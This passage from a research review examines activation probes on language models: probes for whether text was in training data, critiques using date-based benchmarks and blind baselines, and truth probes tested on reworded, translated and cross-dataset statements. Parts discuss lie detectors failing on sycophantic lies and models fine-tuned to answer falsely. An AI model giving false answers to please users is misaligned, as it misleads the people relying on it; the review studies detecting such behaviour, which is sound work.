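The probe thus learns its weights $w$ from one model and applies them to another:

$$\text{training: } \sigma\big(w \cdot h_\ell^{\text{proxy}}(s)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{testing: } \sigma\big(w \cdot h_\ell^{\text{target}}(s)\big)$$

where $h_\ell(s)$ is the last-token activation for text $s$ at layer $\ell$. Liu and colleagues chose the layer and the learning rate on a fifth of the benchmark and tested on the rest.

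The random split is the best part of this design. Both halves come from the same source and period, so the probe cannot learn to tell old text from new. The design's weakness is that it assumes two passes of fine-tuning affect the model in the same way as pretraining. Rupa and Andy's result is evidence against this assumption, because their probe failed on a string learned in fine-tuning, though they tested only a very small model.

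The template may also affect the results. In one test, it raised the AUC from 0.543 to 0.592. Because the template is a question about whether a statement is correct, the last activation could reflect the model's assessment of the statement as well as any effect of having seen it in training.

In Liu and colleagues' tests on WikiMIA, the probe reached an AUC of 0.698 with Pythia-2.8B. The best method based on the model's output, which compared the text's perplexity under the target model and a smaller one, reached 0.655. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of unseen texts, the probe found 17 to 20 per cent of the seen ones.

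Liu and colleagues also built a harder benchmark, ArxivMIA, from the abstracts of computer science and mathematics papers. The seen abstracts come from RedPajama, a public training corpus, and the unseen ones date from 2024 or later. Here the probe reached 0.603 with OpenLLaMA-13B, scoring higher on computer science (0.673) than on mathematics (0.574). Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematical text is harder for models to memorize.

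Both benchmarks have a date gap, although the probe's training set does not. One baseline result suggests that the gap matters. Other things being equal, a text should be more predictable to a model that trained on it. But using TinyLLaMA's loss to pick out the seen abstracts in ArxivMIA gave an AUC of 0.451, slightly worse than guessing. The unseen abstracts tended to be more predictable, so the two sets must differ in some way besides whether the model trained on them.

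With TinyLLaMA, the score also depended more on the benchmark than on the probe's training text. A probe trained on abstracts scored 0.732 on WikiMIA, almost as high as one trained on Wikipedia text (0.743), but a probe trained on Wikipedia text scored only 0.518 on ArxivMIA. WikiMIA may be easier because models remember Wikipedia better, or because its two sets are six years apart.

Liu and colleagues ran one test without an obvious date gap. They used Contam-1.4b, a 1.4-billion-parameter model that another research group had trained on data with questions from standard benchmarks deliberately inserted. They used a probe to try to distinguish the inserted questions from others in the same datasets. The probe reached an AUC of 0.540 on PubMedQA, whose inserted questions appeared once in the training data, and 0.519 on CommonsenseQA, whose inserted questions appeared twice. If the test used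 four fifths of the 2,000 questions, as in their other experiments, chance would typically move an AUC by about 0.014. By that estimate, 0.519 is indistinguishable from guessing, and 0.540 is probably a little better.

The missing date gap probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 0.698, because one or two copies of a question are very little exposure and the web repeats much of what Wikipedia covers. Still, these scores come closest to measuring exposure alone, and they are close to chance.

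### Separating the same sets without the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) raise the main objection to all these benchmarks in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. (Membership inference means deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data.) They took eight published evaluation sets and tried to separate seen from unseen items without querying the model. If the seen and unseen items differed only in whether the model had trained on them, no such method could do better than guessing.

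They used three simple techniques. The first extracts every date from a text and labels the text "seen" if all the dates fall before a threshold. The second is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words a text contains. The third searches for short sequences of words or characters that are much more common in seen items, and flags any item that contains one. They trained the classifier on 80 per cent of the items and tested it on the rest to check that it had not just memorized individual texts. They also tested the selected sequences on items left out of the search.

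| Evaluation set | Seen items | Unseen items | Measure | Best attack using the model | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Events before 2017 | Events from 2023 on | Seen items found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorized | Books first published from 2023 on | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Articles from before March 2020 | Articles from after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
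| Temporal arXiv | Papers from before July 2020 | Papers from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Seen items found at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, month against month | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Seen items found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg | Old books added before February 2019 | Old books added later | Seen items found at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |
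| LAION-MI | Image captions in English | Captions translated into English | Seen items found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |

The blind baseline outperformed the attacks on every set. On WikiMIA, checking dates alone found 52.3 per cent of the seen items at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, more than the best attack did, and the bag-of-words classifier found nearly all of them. Liu and colleagues' probe had found at most a fifth at the same false alarm rate.

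The margins are small on some sets, but the Gutenberg set shows how hard it is to make two collections alike. An earlier team had restricted both groups to books published between 1850 and 1910. Das and colleagues could still tell many of the seen books from the unseen ones by the preface that the Gutenberg website adds, because the site had at some point changed its links from ".htm" to ".html". When they used only the text of the books, they still identified 16.6 per cent of the seen books while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the unseen ones.

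Choosing texts close to the cutoff reduces the problem but does not remove it. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a term from the template of a computer-vision conference. GPT-4's release and the conference's submission deadline were both in March.

Das and colleagues conclude that scores on these sets provide no evidence of exposure. A blind baseline shows that a date cue was available, but a particular probe may not have used it. Liu and colleagues' probe is less likely than most to have relied on dates, because it was trained on a random split, whereas the bag-of-words classifier was trained on WikiMIA's own labels. But their probe could still be detecting familiar facts. If fine-tuning produces a direction that roughly tracks whether the model knows about a topic, a page about a 2014 hurricane would score higher along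 it than a page about a 2023 balloon, even if the model had never trained on the hurricane page. Das and colleagues did not test ArxivMIA, but the time gap between its two sets is much longer than a month, and a month was enough to change the vocabulary of arXiv papers.

### LUMIA, memTrace and AttenMIA

Three later methods use more of the model's internal signals and have much higher reported scores. All three train their classifiers on the benchmarks' labels, so when a benchmark separates seen from unseen text by date, the classifiers can learn directly to tell old text from new.

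In *LUMIA*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024) average the activations over all the tokens of a text and train a separate probe, a small neural network, at every layer. They dropped the proxy model because it isn't guaranteed to work like the original. Their AUC on WikiMIA was 0.99.

LUMIA also replies to Das and colleagues by treating the blind scores as a baseline to beat. The gain is negligible on WikiMIA, because the baseline there is already listed at 0.987, but it is large on some other sets split by date. On the set that compares all arXiv papers with one month's worth, LUMIA reached 0.93 and the blind baseline about 0.7.

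A probe must beat the blind baseline to show that it detects exposure, but beating it is not enough. Activations contain a lot of information about a text's subject and style, so a probe trained on them may simply predict the text's date better than word counts do. A stronger test would apply the same kind of probe to a model that had trained on neither set. If the probe scored as high there, exposure could not be the reason.

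The results by layer in the Pythia models fit this reading. LUMIA's probes did best on dated sets at around layers 3 to 5, and on undated sets at around layer 10 and layers 15 to 18. Early layers stay close to the words of the input, so one would expect to find cues such as years and names there. In the GPT-Neo models, however, the best layers were always late.

The undated sets come from MIMIR, a benchmark that takes its seen texts from the Pile's training portion and its unseen texts from the Pile's test portion. Its lightly filtered version excludes unseen texts that share more than 80 per cent of their 13-word sequences with the training data. On that version, with Pythia-12B, LUMIA scored between 0.57 and 0.60 on six of the seven types of text and 0.77 on GitHub code. Part of the excess over 0.5 may come from reporting the best layer's score, because each test set had only about 400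 texts.

With the strictest filter, which allows only 20 per cent overlap in seven-word sequences, LUMIA's score on PubMed papers rose from 0.58 to 0.98. The score may have risen because the filter removes "unseen" texts that the model had partly seen elsewhere, which makes the label more accurate. But the filter also selects unusual texts, which a classifier can learn to recognise without any help from exposure. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues did not compare the filtered sets with a blind baseline, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

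memTrace, which Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Breadcrumbs*, describe, gives the classifier statistics about how the model processes a text instead of the activations themselves. For Pythia-1B there are 2,085 of them. They include how concentrated the attention is, how much the activations change from one layer to the next, and how confident each layer's predictions would be. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then sorts the texts into seen and unseen.

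memTrace's average AUC was 0.85. On WikiMIA it ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 depending on the model, below the bag-of-words classifier's 0.987. The scores on the lightly filtered version of MIMIR are more interesting because that version has no date gap. With Pythia-6.9B, memTrace reached 0.89 on Wikipedia text, while methods based on the model's output scored between 0.47 and 0.56.

Makhija and colleagues also tested the classifier on seen texts in which another model had replaced about 15 per cent of the words. The subject and period stayed the same, but with Pythia-1B the classifier labelled only 14.6 per cent of the altered Wikipedia texts as seen. This suggests that it responds more to exact wording than to topic. But the replacements may also have made the texts less natural, which alone would change statistics based on confidence.

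memTrace's 0.89 is hard to reconcile with LUMIA's 0.57 on the same version of MIMIR's Wikipedia set, especially since LUMIA used a larger Pythia model, which should have made exposure easier to detect. memTrace's attention statistics may capture something that LUMIA's averaged activations lose. The obvious check would be a blind baseline on the same texts, but Makhija and colleagues did not run one. They argue that earlier attacks failed because those attacks used only the model's outputs. They also say Das and colleagues found that attacks barely beat blind baselines, but Das and colleagues actually found that the blind baselines beat the attacks.

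*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses only attention weights. One group of features measures how similar the attention patterns are in consecutive layers. Another measures how much the patterns shift when the researcher drops or replaces some tokens, or puts an unrelated text in front. The idea is that a small change turns a seen text into an unseen one but leaves an unseen text unseen.

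On 32-token WikiMIA snippets, AttenMIA's AUC ranged from 0.976 to 0.997 across five models. On 128-token snippets, the average fell to about 0.94. Zaree and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in longer contexts, but longer text should offer more evidence of exposure, which is how Makhija and colleagues explain their high scores on BookMIA.

On MIMIR, AttenMIA averaged between 0.75 and 0.87, with near-perfect scores on code and mathematics. In the same comparison, perplexity alone scored up to 0.88 on code, similar to its score on the strictly filtered version of the benchmark. AttenMIA's scores may therefore be partly due to the filter. Zaree and colleagues mainly compare AttenMIA with attacks on the model's output, which cannot show how well the text alone would predict whether the model was trained on it.

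| Method | What the classifier uses | AUC on WikiMIA (date gap) | AUC on sets without a date gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Last-token activation at one layer | 0.66–0.70 | 0.52 and 0.54 (contaminated model) |
| LUMIA | Average activation, one probe per layer | 0.99 | 0.57–0.77 (MIMIR, light filter) |
| memTrace | About 2,000 statistics on activations, attention and confidence | 0.79–0.94 | 0.59–0.90 (MIMIR, light filter) |
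| AttenMIA | Attention patterns and their response to edits | 0.98–1.00 (32 tokens) | 0.75–0.87 on average (MIMIR) |
| Bag of words | The words of the text | 0.99 | No score reported |

### Past events, future events and training order

Researchers can also train a probe to separate events before a model's cutoff from events after it, for instance using news headlines. Such a probe could be useful if it showed that a model can distinguish events beyond its knowledge. But high accuracy on ordinary headlines would face the same objection as the WikiMIA scores, because any reader can tell the date of a headline about a new president or product. Researchers have to remove such date cues to test whether the probe detects unfamiliarity.

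In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) studied training order using questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They replaced every name with a random string such as "sjdhf", so that a question would not reveal when the model had learned about that person. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another. The test questions used a template that had not occurred in fine-tuning.

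A linear probe on the activations distinguished people in the first group from people in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy. The probe was trained on other people from the same two groups, so it could not have relied on memorized names. With more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy was about 80 per cent. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart.

Three controls show convincingly that the signal comes from the order of training and not from the texts alone. Accuracy fell to 50 per cent when Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed all six groups from the start of fine-tuning, when they probed the model before fine-tuning, and when they shuffled the probe's labels. They also report that differences in loss, confidence or activation size do not fully explain the signal.

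The same direction in the activations also reflected whether the model had seen a group in training. Groups it had not yet trained on lay at one end, and the group it had trained on most recently lay at the other. Training on an earlier group again moved that group to the recent end, and training on a group for longer also moved it in that direction. Some of the ordering remained after 30 more passes over mixed data, when the probe was still right about 63 per cent of the time.

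So a model's activations can show whether, and roughly how recently, it learned about a subject, even when the text contains no date cue. A probe for past and future events might pick up this signal. But the experiment trained on the six groups one after another, normally with the same number of passes over each, whereas in real pretraining a more recent subject can have less coverage. An event from the month before the cutoff appears in few documents, while a war from decades earlier appears in a huge number. The result also applies to subjects rather than texts, because the model had never trained on the test questions themselves.

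### When a truth probe scores lower on new text

Suppose a truth probe has an AUC of 0.95 on statements about events before the cutoff and 0.60 on statements about later ones. The drop shows that the first score does not carry over to new events. The probe may have relied on recall or familiarity, but two other explanations are at least as likely.

A truth probe may fail on text from after the training cutoff because the model lacks the facts, in which case even a good probe could do no better than chance. The new vocabulary may also shift the activations into a region where the probe has no training examples, even if the model could classify the statements correctly.

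A researcher can test whether the model lacks the relevant facts by putting a news report about the balloon in front of the statement and running the probe again. The wording and the subject are still new to the model, but the information is now available. If the AUC recovers, missing knowledge was probably the main cause. If it does not, the researcher can train a fresh probe on new statements with their reports. If that probe succeeds on further new statements, the activations contain the answer and the old direction has failed to transfer. The reports could introduce a new shortcut, because a true statement usually shares more words with its report than a false one does. The false statements should therefore reuse the report's names and dates as well.

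The choice of metric can also create a drop or hide one. Suppose a probe gives an old true statement 0.90, an old false one 0.40, a new true one 0.35 and a new false one 0.10. The true statement ranks higher within each period, so both AUCs are 1. The pooled AUC is only 0.75, because the new true statement ranks below the old false one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe would call both new statements false. Giving unfamiliar statements lower scores would be a serious fault in a lie detector, and a researcher who reported only the AUC for each period would miss it.

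A probe score that stays high on post-cutoff text is good evidence that the probe does not depend on the model having seen those exact sentences in training. It is weaker evidence that the probe detects truth. If the false statements are less plausible than the true ones, for example because they place a film festival in a town that has never held one, the model can rank them correctly without any information about the event.

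## What happens to truth probes when familiar statements are reworded

A statement about an event after the training cutoff is new to the model in its wording, its facts and often its vocabulary. Rewording a familiar statement changes less because the facts stay the same. A model that saw many times in training that Paris is in France still has that information when the sentence is misspelled, oddly ordered or translated into Spanish. If a truth probe scores lower on these versions, the cause must be the new wording or some damage done by the rewording.

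In October 2025, Haller and colleagues used more than 2,000 probes to test what happens when familiar statements are reworded. They concluded that language models can tell true statements from false ones mainly when the statements look like text from pretraining. Their results show that truth is harder to read from activations when the text is garbled, but are much weaker evidence that a model's knowledge is tied to the wording it saw in training.

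### Refitting the probe on altered text

Many earlier tests trained a probe on ordinary statements and then applied it to altered ones. A low score could mean that the activations no longer carry information about truth, or that they carry it along a different direction from the one the probe learned. Haller and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity by training a new probe on each altered version and testing it on other statements altered in the same way, so their study tests the model's representation and not only how well one probe transfers.

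1. They took statements from four datasets. True-False has simple statements on six topics, such as cities and animals. The other three are question sets, so each item joins a question to one of its possible answers: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), OpenBookQA (questions that often need some reasoning) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).
2. They altered every statement in several ways: one to five typos, stray punctuation every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters, negation, "Yoda" word order ("In France the city of Paris is"), and machine translation into French and Spanish.
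3. They ran each version through the model and recorded the activation at the last token. They tried up to six layers, picked the one that worked best on the original statements, and used it for the altered versions too.
4. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network, using six-fold cross-validation. A third method, P(True), used no activations. It asked the model whether the statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.
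5. They plotted each version's AUC against its average perplexity and fitted a straight line. A steep downward slope means that truth becomes hard to detect quickly as the text becomes less predictable.

The ten models were four from the Llama 3 family (1 to 70 billion parameters), two from Gemma 3 and four from OLMo. On the original True-False statements, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All three then declined as perplexity rose, with slopes of −0.43 for the neural network, −0.46 for the linear probe and −0.64 for P(True). The neural network's slopes varied widely between models and datasets:

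| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | +0.08 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.49 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

To test whether the declines came from facts the model barely knew, Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in the standard test. Truth was easier to detect on these questions, with a higher AUC, but detection was no more robust to changes in the text. AUC fell at a similar rate, with a slope of −0.67, against −0.53 for the full set. With P(True), the slopes were −0.67 and −0.59.

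### What the slopes measure

The paper calls these figures standardized slopes. Normally that means the slope $b$ rescaled by the standard deviations of the two variables:

$$\beta = b\,\frac{s_{\text{perplexity}}}{s_{\text{AUC}}}$$

With a single predictor, a standardized slope equals the correlation between the two variables, so it must lie between −1 and 1. Slopes of −1.76 and −5.30 are therefore impossible under the usual definition, and neither the main text nor the appendix gives another. The figures might be AUC points per unit or per standard deviation of perplexity.

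Measuring AUC loss per unit of perplexity affects which models look robust. Suppose the same typos lower the AUC of two models from 0.96 to 0.80. If perplexity rises by 20 in one model and by 80 in the other, their slopes are −0.8 and −0.2 AUC points per unit of perplexity, although both lost 16 points. Large models usually predict text better than small ones, which could make their perplexities span a narrower range. This may partly explain Llama-3.1-70B's steep slopes, so they are weak evidence that larger models have more fragile knowledge.

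A flat slope can be just as misleading. Haller and colleagues excluded Llama-3.2-1B from their comparison of model sizes because its AUC on the original statements was only 0.59, which left little room for it to fall. The linear probe on Gemma-3 4B had a slope of 0.00 on all four datasets, which could mean that the representation is very robust or that the probe never worked.

The MMLU slope of −1.76 comes from a subset of 11 topics. With the same model and the same kind of probe, the slope for the full set of topics was −0.53. Text length helps explain the difference, because three of the 11 topics are history exams whose questions include long passages. Across all of MMLU, the five topics with the longest texts (three in history, plus professional law and professional medicine) have the five steepest slopes. The signs of the slopes are therefore more informative than their sizes.

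### Translation, negation and well-covered topics

The results for typos, punctuation noise and Yoda word order were consistent with truth probes simply losing accuracy as text becomes less familiar, in which case AUC should fall when perplexity rises and otherwise stay the same. Translation did not fit this pattern, because it lowered AUC markedly while leaving perplexity about the same. Perhaps the model learned many of these facts mainly in English and cannot use them as well in French. Its use of those facts would then depend on the language of a statement, which is much broader than depending on the exact wording.

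More mundane explanations are also possible. Haller and colleagues chose the layer using English statements, and another layer might work better for French. Machine translation can also garble names. Perplexity is also hard to compare across languages, because a tokenizer built mainly for English may split French words into more pieces, and the later pieces of a word are easy to predict.

Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUC of the two activation probes, although P(True) got worse. The stable AUC is weak evidence for a robust representation of truth, because the probes were refit on the negated statements. A probe that relies on the association between "Paris" and "France" ranks negated statements backwards, but if it is retrained on them, it can reverse its sign and score as well as before.

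Poulis and colleagues provide better evidence on negation. They measured how much of the truth-related variation in activations lay along two directions, one that reverses when a statement is negated and one that stays the same. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation and the stable one for about 10 per cent. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and in the middle layers the stable direction accounted for more. In those middle layers, probes trained only on affirmative statements about cities also worked on negated ones. So for simple facts, the middle layers carry something closer to truth than to word association.

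Familiarity also did not predict which subjects would be robust. Electrical engineering questions had a high average perplexity (19.3) and a gentle slope (−0.20), whereas US history questions had a low perplexity (6.3) and a steep slope (−1.80). Haller and colleagues suggest that adding more pretraining text on a subject may do little to improve robustness. But the history questions were over ten times as long. Electrical engineering also started from an AUC of only 0.64, against 0.81 for US history, so its AUC had less room to fall. These differences make the comparison weak evidence for or against an effect of pretraining coverage.

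### Damaged text and unfamiliar text

Haller and colleagues describe all their alterations except negation as preserving meaning, but a typo can change a statement's meaning. Replacing one letter turns "Tehran is in Iran" into "Tehran is in Iraq", and the altered statement would still be labeled true. A probe could match that label only by luck. Typos can therefore lower the best score that the input allows, which Garg calls the ceiling. Haller and colleagues did not estimate this ceiling, for example by asking people to judge the same misspelled statements.

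Stray punctuation is a cleaner test because it adds characters without removing any. A reader could delete the extra marks and recover the sentence, so lost information is a poor explanation for a drop in AUC on this text. The model may instead be failing to reassemble the broken words, since a comma in the middle of "France" replaces a common token with several unusual fragments. This difficulty in reading damaged text would affect a model with perfectly general knowledge of geography as well as one that had memorized particular sentences.

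The experimental design also adds some loss. Because the layer is fixed in advance, a truth signal that moved to a different layer would look like one that had weakened. Noisy text may also make activations more varied, so that a probe needs more examples to find the same boundary, but Haller and colleagues gave every probe the same amount of training.

The other weak link is the use of perplexity as a stand-in for resemblance to the pretraining data. Haller and colleagues checked it against Dolma, OLMo's training corpus. For a statement $s$ containing $m$ six-token sequences $g_1,\dots,g_m$, they looked up how many times each one occurs in the corpus, $c(g_i)$, and computed

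$$\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c(g_i)\right)$$

Across the versions of True-False, this score had a correlation of −0.69 with OLMo's perplexity. That accounts for about half of the variation, but it is based on only 12 points, each an average over one version of the dataset. The correlation is also partly automatic, because a typo both breaks up common sequences and raises the model's perplexity.

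The evidence for using perplexity as a proxy is stronger for unaltered questions. In the paper's list of MMLU topics, the five with the highest perplexity have scores between 4.2 and 5.2 on the corpus measure, while the five with the lowest perplexity have scores between 6.8 and 10.2. So perplexity seems to be a fair guide to how common a text's phrasing is, at least when comparing whole subjects.

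Haller and colleagues redid their main analysis for OLMo-7B-Instruct with corpus counts in place of perplexity. As with perplexity, AUC fell as the text became less common, with a slope of 0.91 for the neural network and 0.36 for P(True). These slopes are positive because higher counts mean more familiar text. They write in the appendix that the decline is steeper with counts than with perplexity, but the perplexity slopes they quote are for Llama-3.1-8B. OLMo's own perplexity slopes were −1.37 and −0.54, which are larger in magnitude than its count slopes, so the claim about steepness does not hold up.

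Researchers still cannot use corpus counts to separate the effects of unfamiliar text from those of damaged text, because heavy typos make text both unfamiliar and damaged. They could make the same alterations to statements the model has never seen and subtract the effect of the alteration itself. They could also use rewordings that people might write. Haller and colleagues considered natural paraphrases but did not test them, because it is hard to automatically produce paraphrases that are unusual enough and still keep the meaning.

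### Natural rewordings

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, September 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. Mishra et al. took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, and paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write every pair in four styles: those of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and a casual internet post. The patient version of a question about heart failure begins "My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure", while the clinical note reads "Most common etiology R-sided HF?"

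They trained linear probes on 400 of the questions and tested them on the other 100, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some probes only on the textbook style. For others, they used the same style for training and testing, as Haller and colleagues did.

| Style | Average perplexity | AUC, probe trained on textbook style | AUC, probe trained on the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
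| Textbook | 8.6 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Patient | 13.1 | 0.728 | 0.790 |
| Casual post | 51.6 | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Clinical note | 62.0 | 0.631 | 0.684 |

The textbook probe lost more on styles with higher perplexity, as expected if probes work better on familiar text, but the losses were modest. Perplexity was six times higher for casual posts than for textbook prose, yet a probe trained on casual posts scored only 0.05 lower than one trained on textbook prose. Even that difference is uncertain, because with 100 test questions the 95 per cent interval for a single model extends about 0.06 either way. The larger drop for clinical notes may be partly due to lost detail, since the notes contain very few words.

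Mishra and colleagues ran two checks on the rewriting. When Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the questions instead of Claude, the textbook probe's average loss on the other three styles was 0.079 rather than 0.095. When they removed questions whose wrong answers had not been fully preserved, the average loss changed by at most 0.0023.

The choice of layer made a bigger difference. The 0.095 figure uses the layer that did best on the test questions for each style, which favors the probe. With one layer per model, picked using only textbook text, the average loss rose to 0.160. Haller and colleagues also picked their layer on unaltered text, which could have exaggerated some of their declines, although refitting the probe should reduce this effect.

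This experiment tests familiar style more than exposure to exact sentences. Claude wrote even the textbook versions, so the probed models had probably not seen any of the four versions word for word, though they may have seen the original questions, which are public. AUC was at least as high for rare diseases as for common ones in all 16 combinations of model and style, which goes against the idea that probes do best on familiar content. But only 38 of the 500 questions concerned rare diseases, and a keyword search had picked them out.

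Small changes around an answer seem to matter even less. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on TruthfulQA answers and tested it on other questions whose answers they had put into stock phrases such as "To be precise, ...". With Qwen2-7B the AUC was 0.926. They report a 7 per cent loss from the 0.998 on the training questions, but most of that loss comes from moving to new questions. The same model's probe scored about 0.94 on new questions with unaltered answers, so the stock phrases, which left the words of each answer intact, lowered the AUC only slightly.

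*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied models deliberately fine-tuned on wrong answers. An "honesty direction" from TruthfulQA questions separated the two classes almost perfectly on the original wording, with an AUC of at least 0.9997. On paraphrases of 106 held-out questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five model types.

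Swapping a few words lowered the score about as much as restructuring the sentence or translating it into another language and back. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUCs were 0.587, 0.593 and 0.579, respectively. If wording were the main cause, heavier rewording should have lowered the score more. The direction may depend on something that any new version of the question disrupts. It may also be a product of the fine-tuning, in which case we can learn little from it about truth probes on ordinary models.

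### From one dataset to another

A probe that has learned only the phrasing of its training statements should fail on a dataset with different questions, style and subjects, and many probes do. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone. It was right 82 per cent of the time on new TruthfulQA items and 54 per cent on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50. Probes trained on more than 40 datasets reached about 70 per cent on types of task they had not trained on. About ten examples per dataset were enough, which suggests that variety mattered more than quantity.

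Cho and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models and investigated why. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had AUCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets. Training on several datasets, excluding the one used for testing, raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. On a fourth set, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, along a direction almost at right angles to the TruthfulQA one, so the activations carried the labels but the TruthfulQA probes used the wrong direction. Haller and colleagues' refitting was meant to separate this case from real loss of information.

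Some probes transfer well without such a mixture. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, where a model gives a false answer to please the user. A probe trained on all the types, including sycophantic lies, did well on each.

Mishra and colleagues' medical probes show that wording is often not the main obstacle. AUC fell by 0.12 when the probes moved from MedQA to the medical questions in MMLU, and by 0.21 when they moved to MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions. The second drop was about twice the average loss from changing style within MedQA. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions as longer MedQA-style cases, with the answers unchanged, did not help. The AUC was 0.559, against 0.561 for the originals. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the problem is how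 the exam's wrong answers were written. When Claude rewrote the answers as well, the AUC rose to 0.727, which fits that suspicion but could also mean that the probe had partly learned how Claude phrases right and wrong answers.

Even a probe that transfers well may be tracking likelihood rather than truth, because true answers tend to be more likely than false ones in most datasets. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that separates the two. The researchers showed a model a scoring rule that rewards false answers, followed by examples answered falsely, until a false answer became the more likely continuation. In two further tests, the truth conflicted with obeying an instruction or with the beliefs of a character the model was playing.

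Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests, and many tracked likelihood or obedience to instructions. A new linear probe passed all three. Its training data combined elementary facts with answers that conflict with an instruction, so that truth and obedience no longer went together. In the likelihood test, likelihood comes from the prompt and not from pretraining, so passing it does not rule out every effect of exposure. But a probe that fails it cannot be trusted on familiar statements, because the true version is usually also the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

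## Whether truth probes respond to known subjects rather than true claims

A model can be familiar with the subject of a sentence it has never seen. The sentence "Paris lies further north than Surat" may be missing from a model's training data, but the data will contain a great deal about Paris. "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" is also a new sentence, but researchers made up both names, so the model has nothing to judge the claim by. Rewording a statement about Paris doesn't make Paris unfamiliar, so researchers have to replace the subject to test whether a truth probe depends on known subjects.

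A probe could learn to detect known subjects if the true statements in its training set were mostly about them. Datasets built from templates, such as Marks and Tegmark's, limit this problem when the same cities appear in both true and false statements. The risk is greater for hallucination detectors, probes that predict whether a model's answer is wrong. Models are more often correct about famous subjects, so fame and correctness are correlated in the detectors' training data.

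### Components that respond to known and unknown names

For a probe to rely on known subjects, the activations must carry a signal that marks them. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, with the help of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. It trains without labels, so researchers must work out afterwards what each direction responds to. For an activation $x$ it computes

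$$a(x) = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad x \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The number $a_j(x)$ is the strength of component $j$, and $d_j$ is its direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for each non-zero component, so only a few components are non-zero on any one token.

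Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and tested whether Gemma 2 could supply facts about them. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They recorded which components fired on the last token of each name. A component's separation score is the share of known names it fires on minus the share of unknown names it fires on. A component that fires on 90 per cent of known names and 5 per cent of unknown ones has a score of 0.85.

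To find components that worked for all four types of subject, they ranked each component by its lowest score across the types. The best ones were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the top "known" component fired on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the top "unknown" component fired on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". A single extra letter can therefore turn a known subject into an unknown one, which may partly explain why truth probes are less accurate on misspelled statements.

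As expected, "unknown" components also fired more often and "known" components less often on the titles of 283 songs released after the training cutoff. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some of the titles may have appeared in earlier text. Their labels are also imperfect, because a model can guess facts about a largely unfamiliar subject or fail on the particular facts they chose.

### Making the model refuse or invent an answer

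To test whether the model uses these components, Ferrando and colleagues added a component's direction to the activations while the model read a question:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d_j$$

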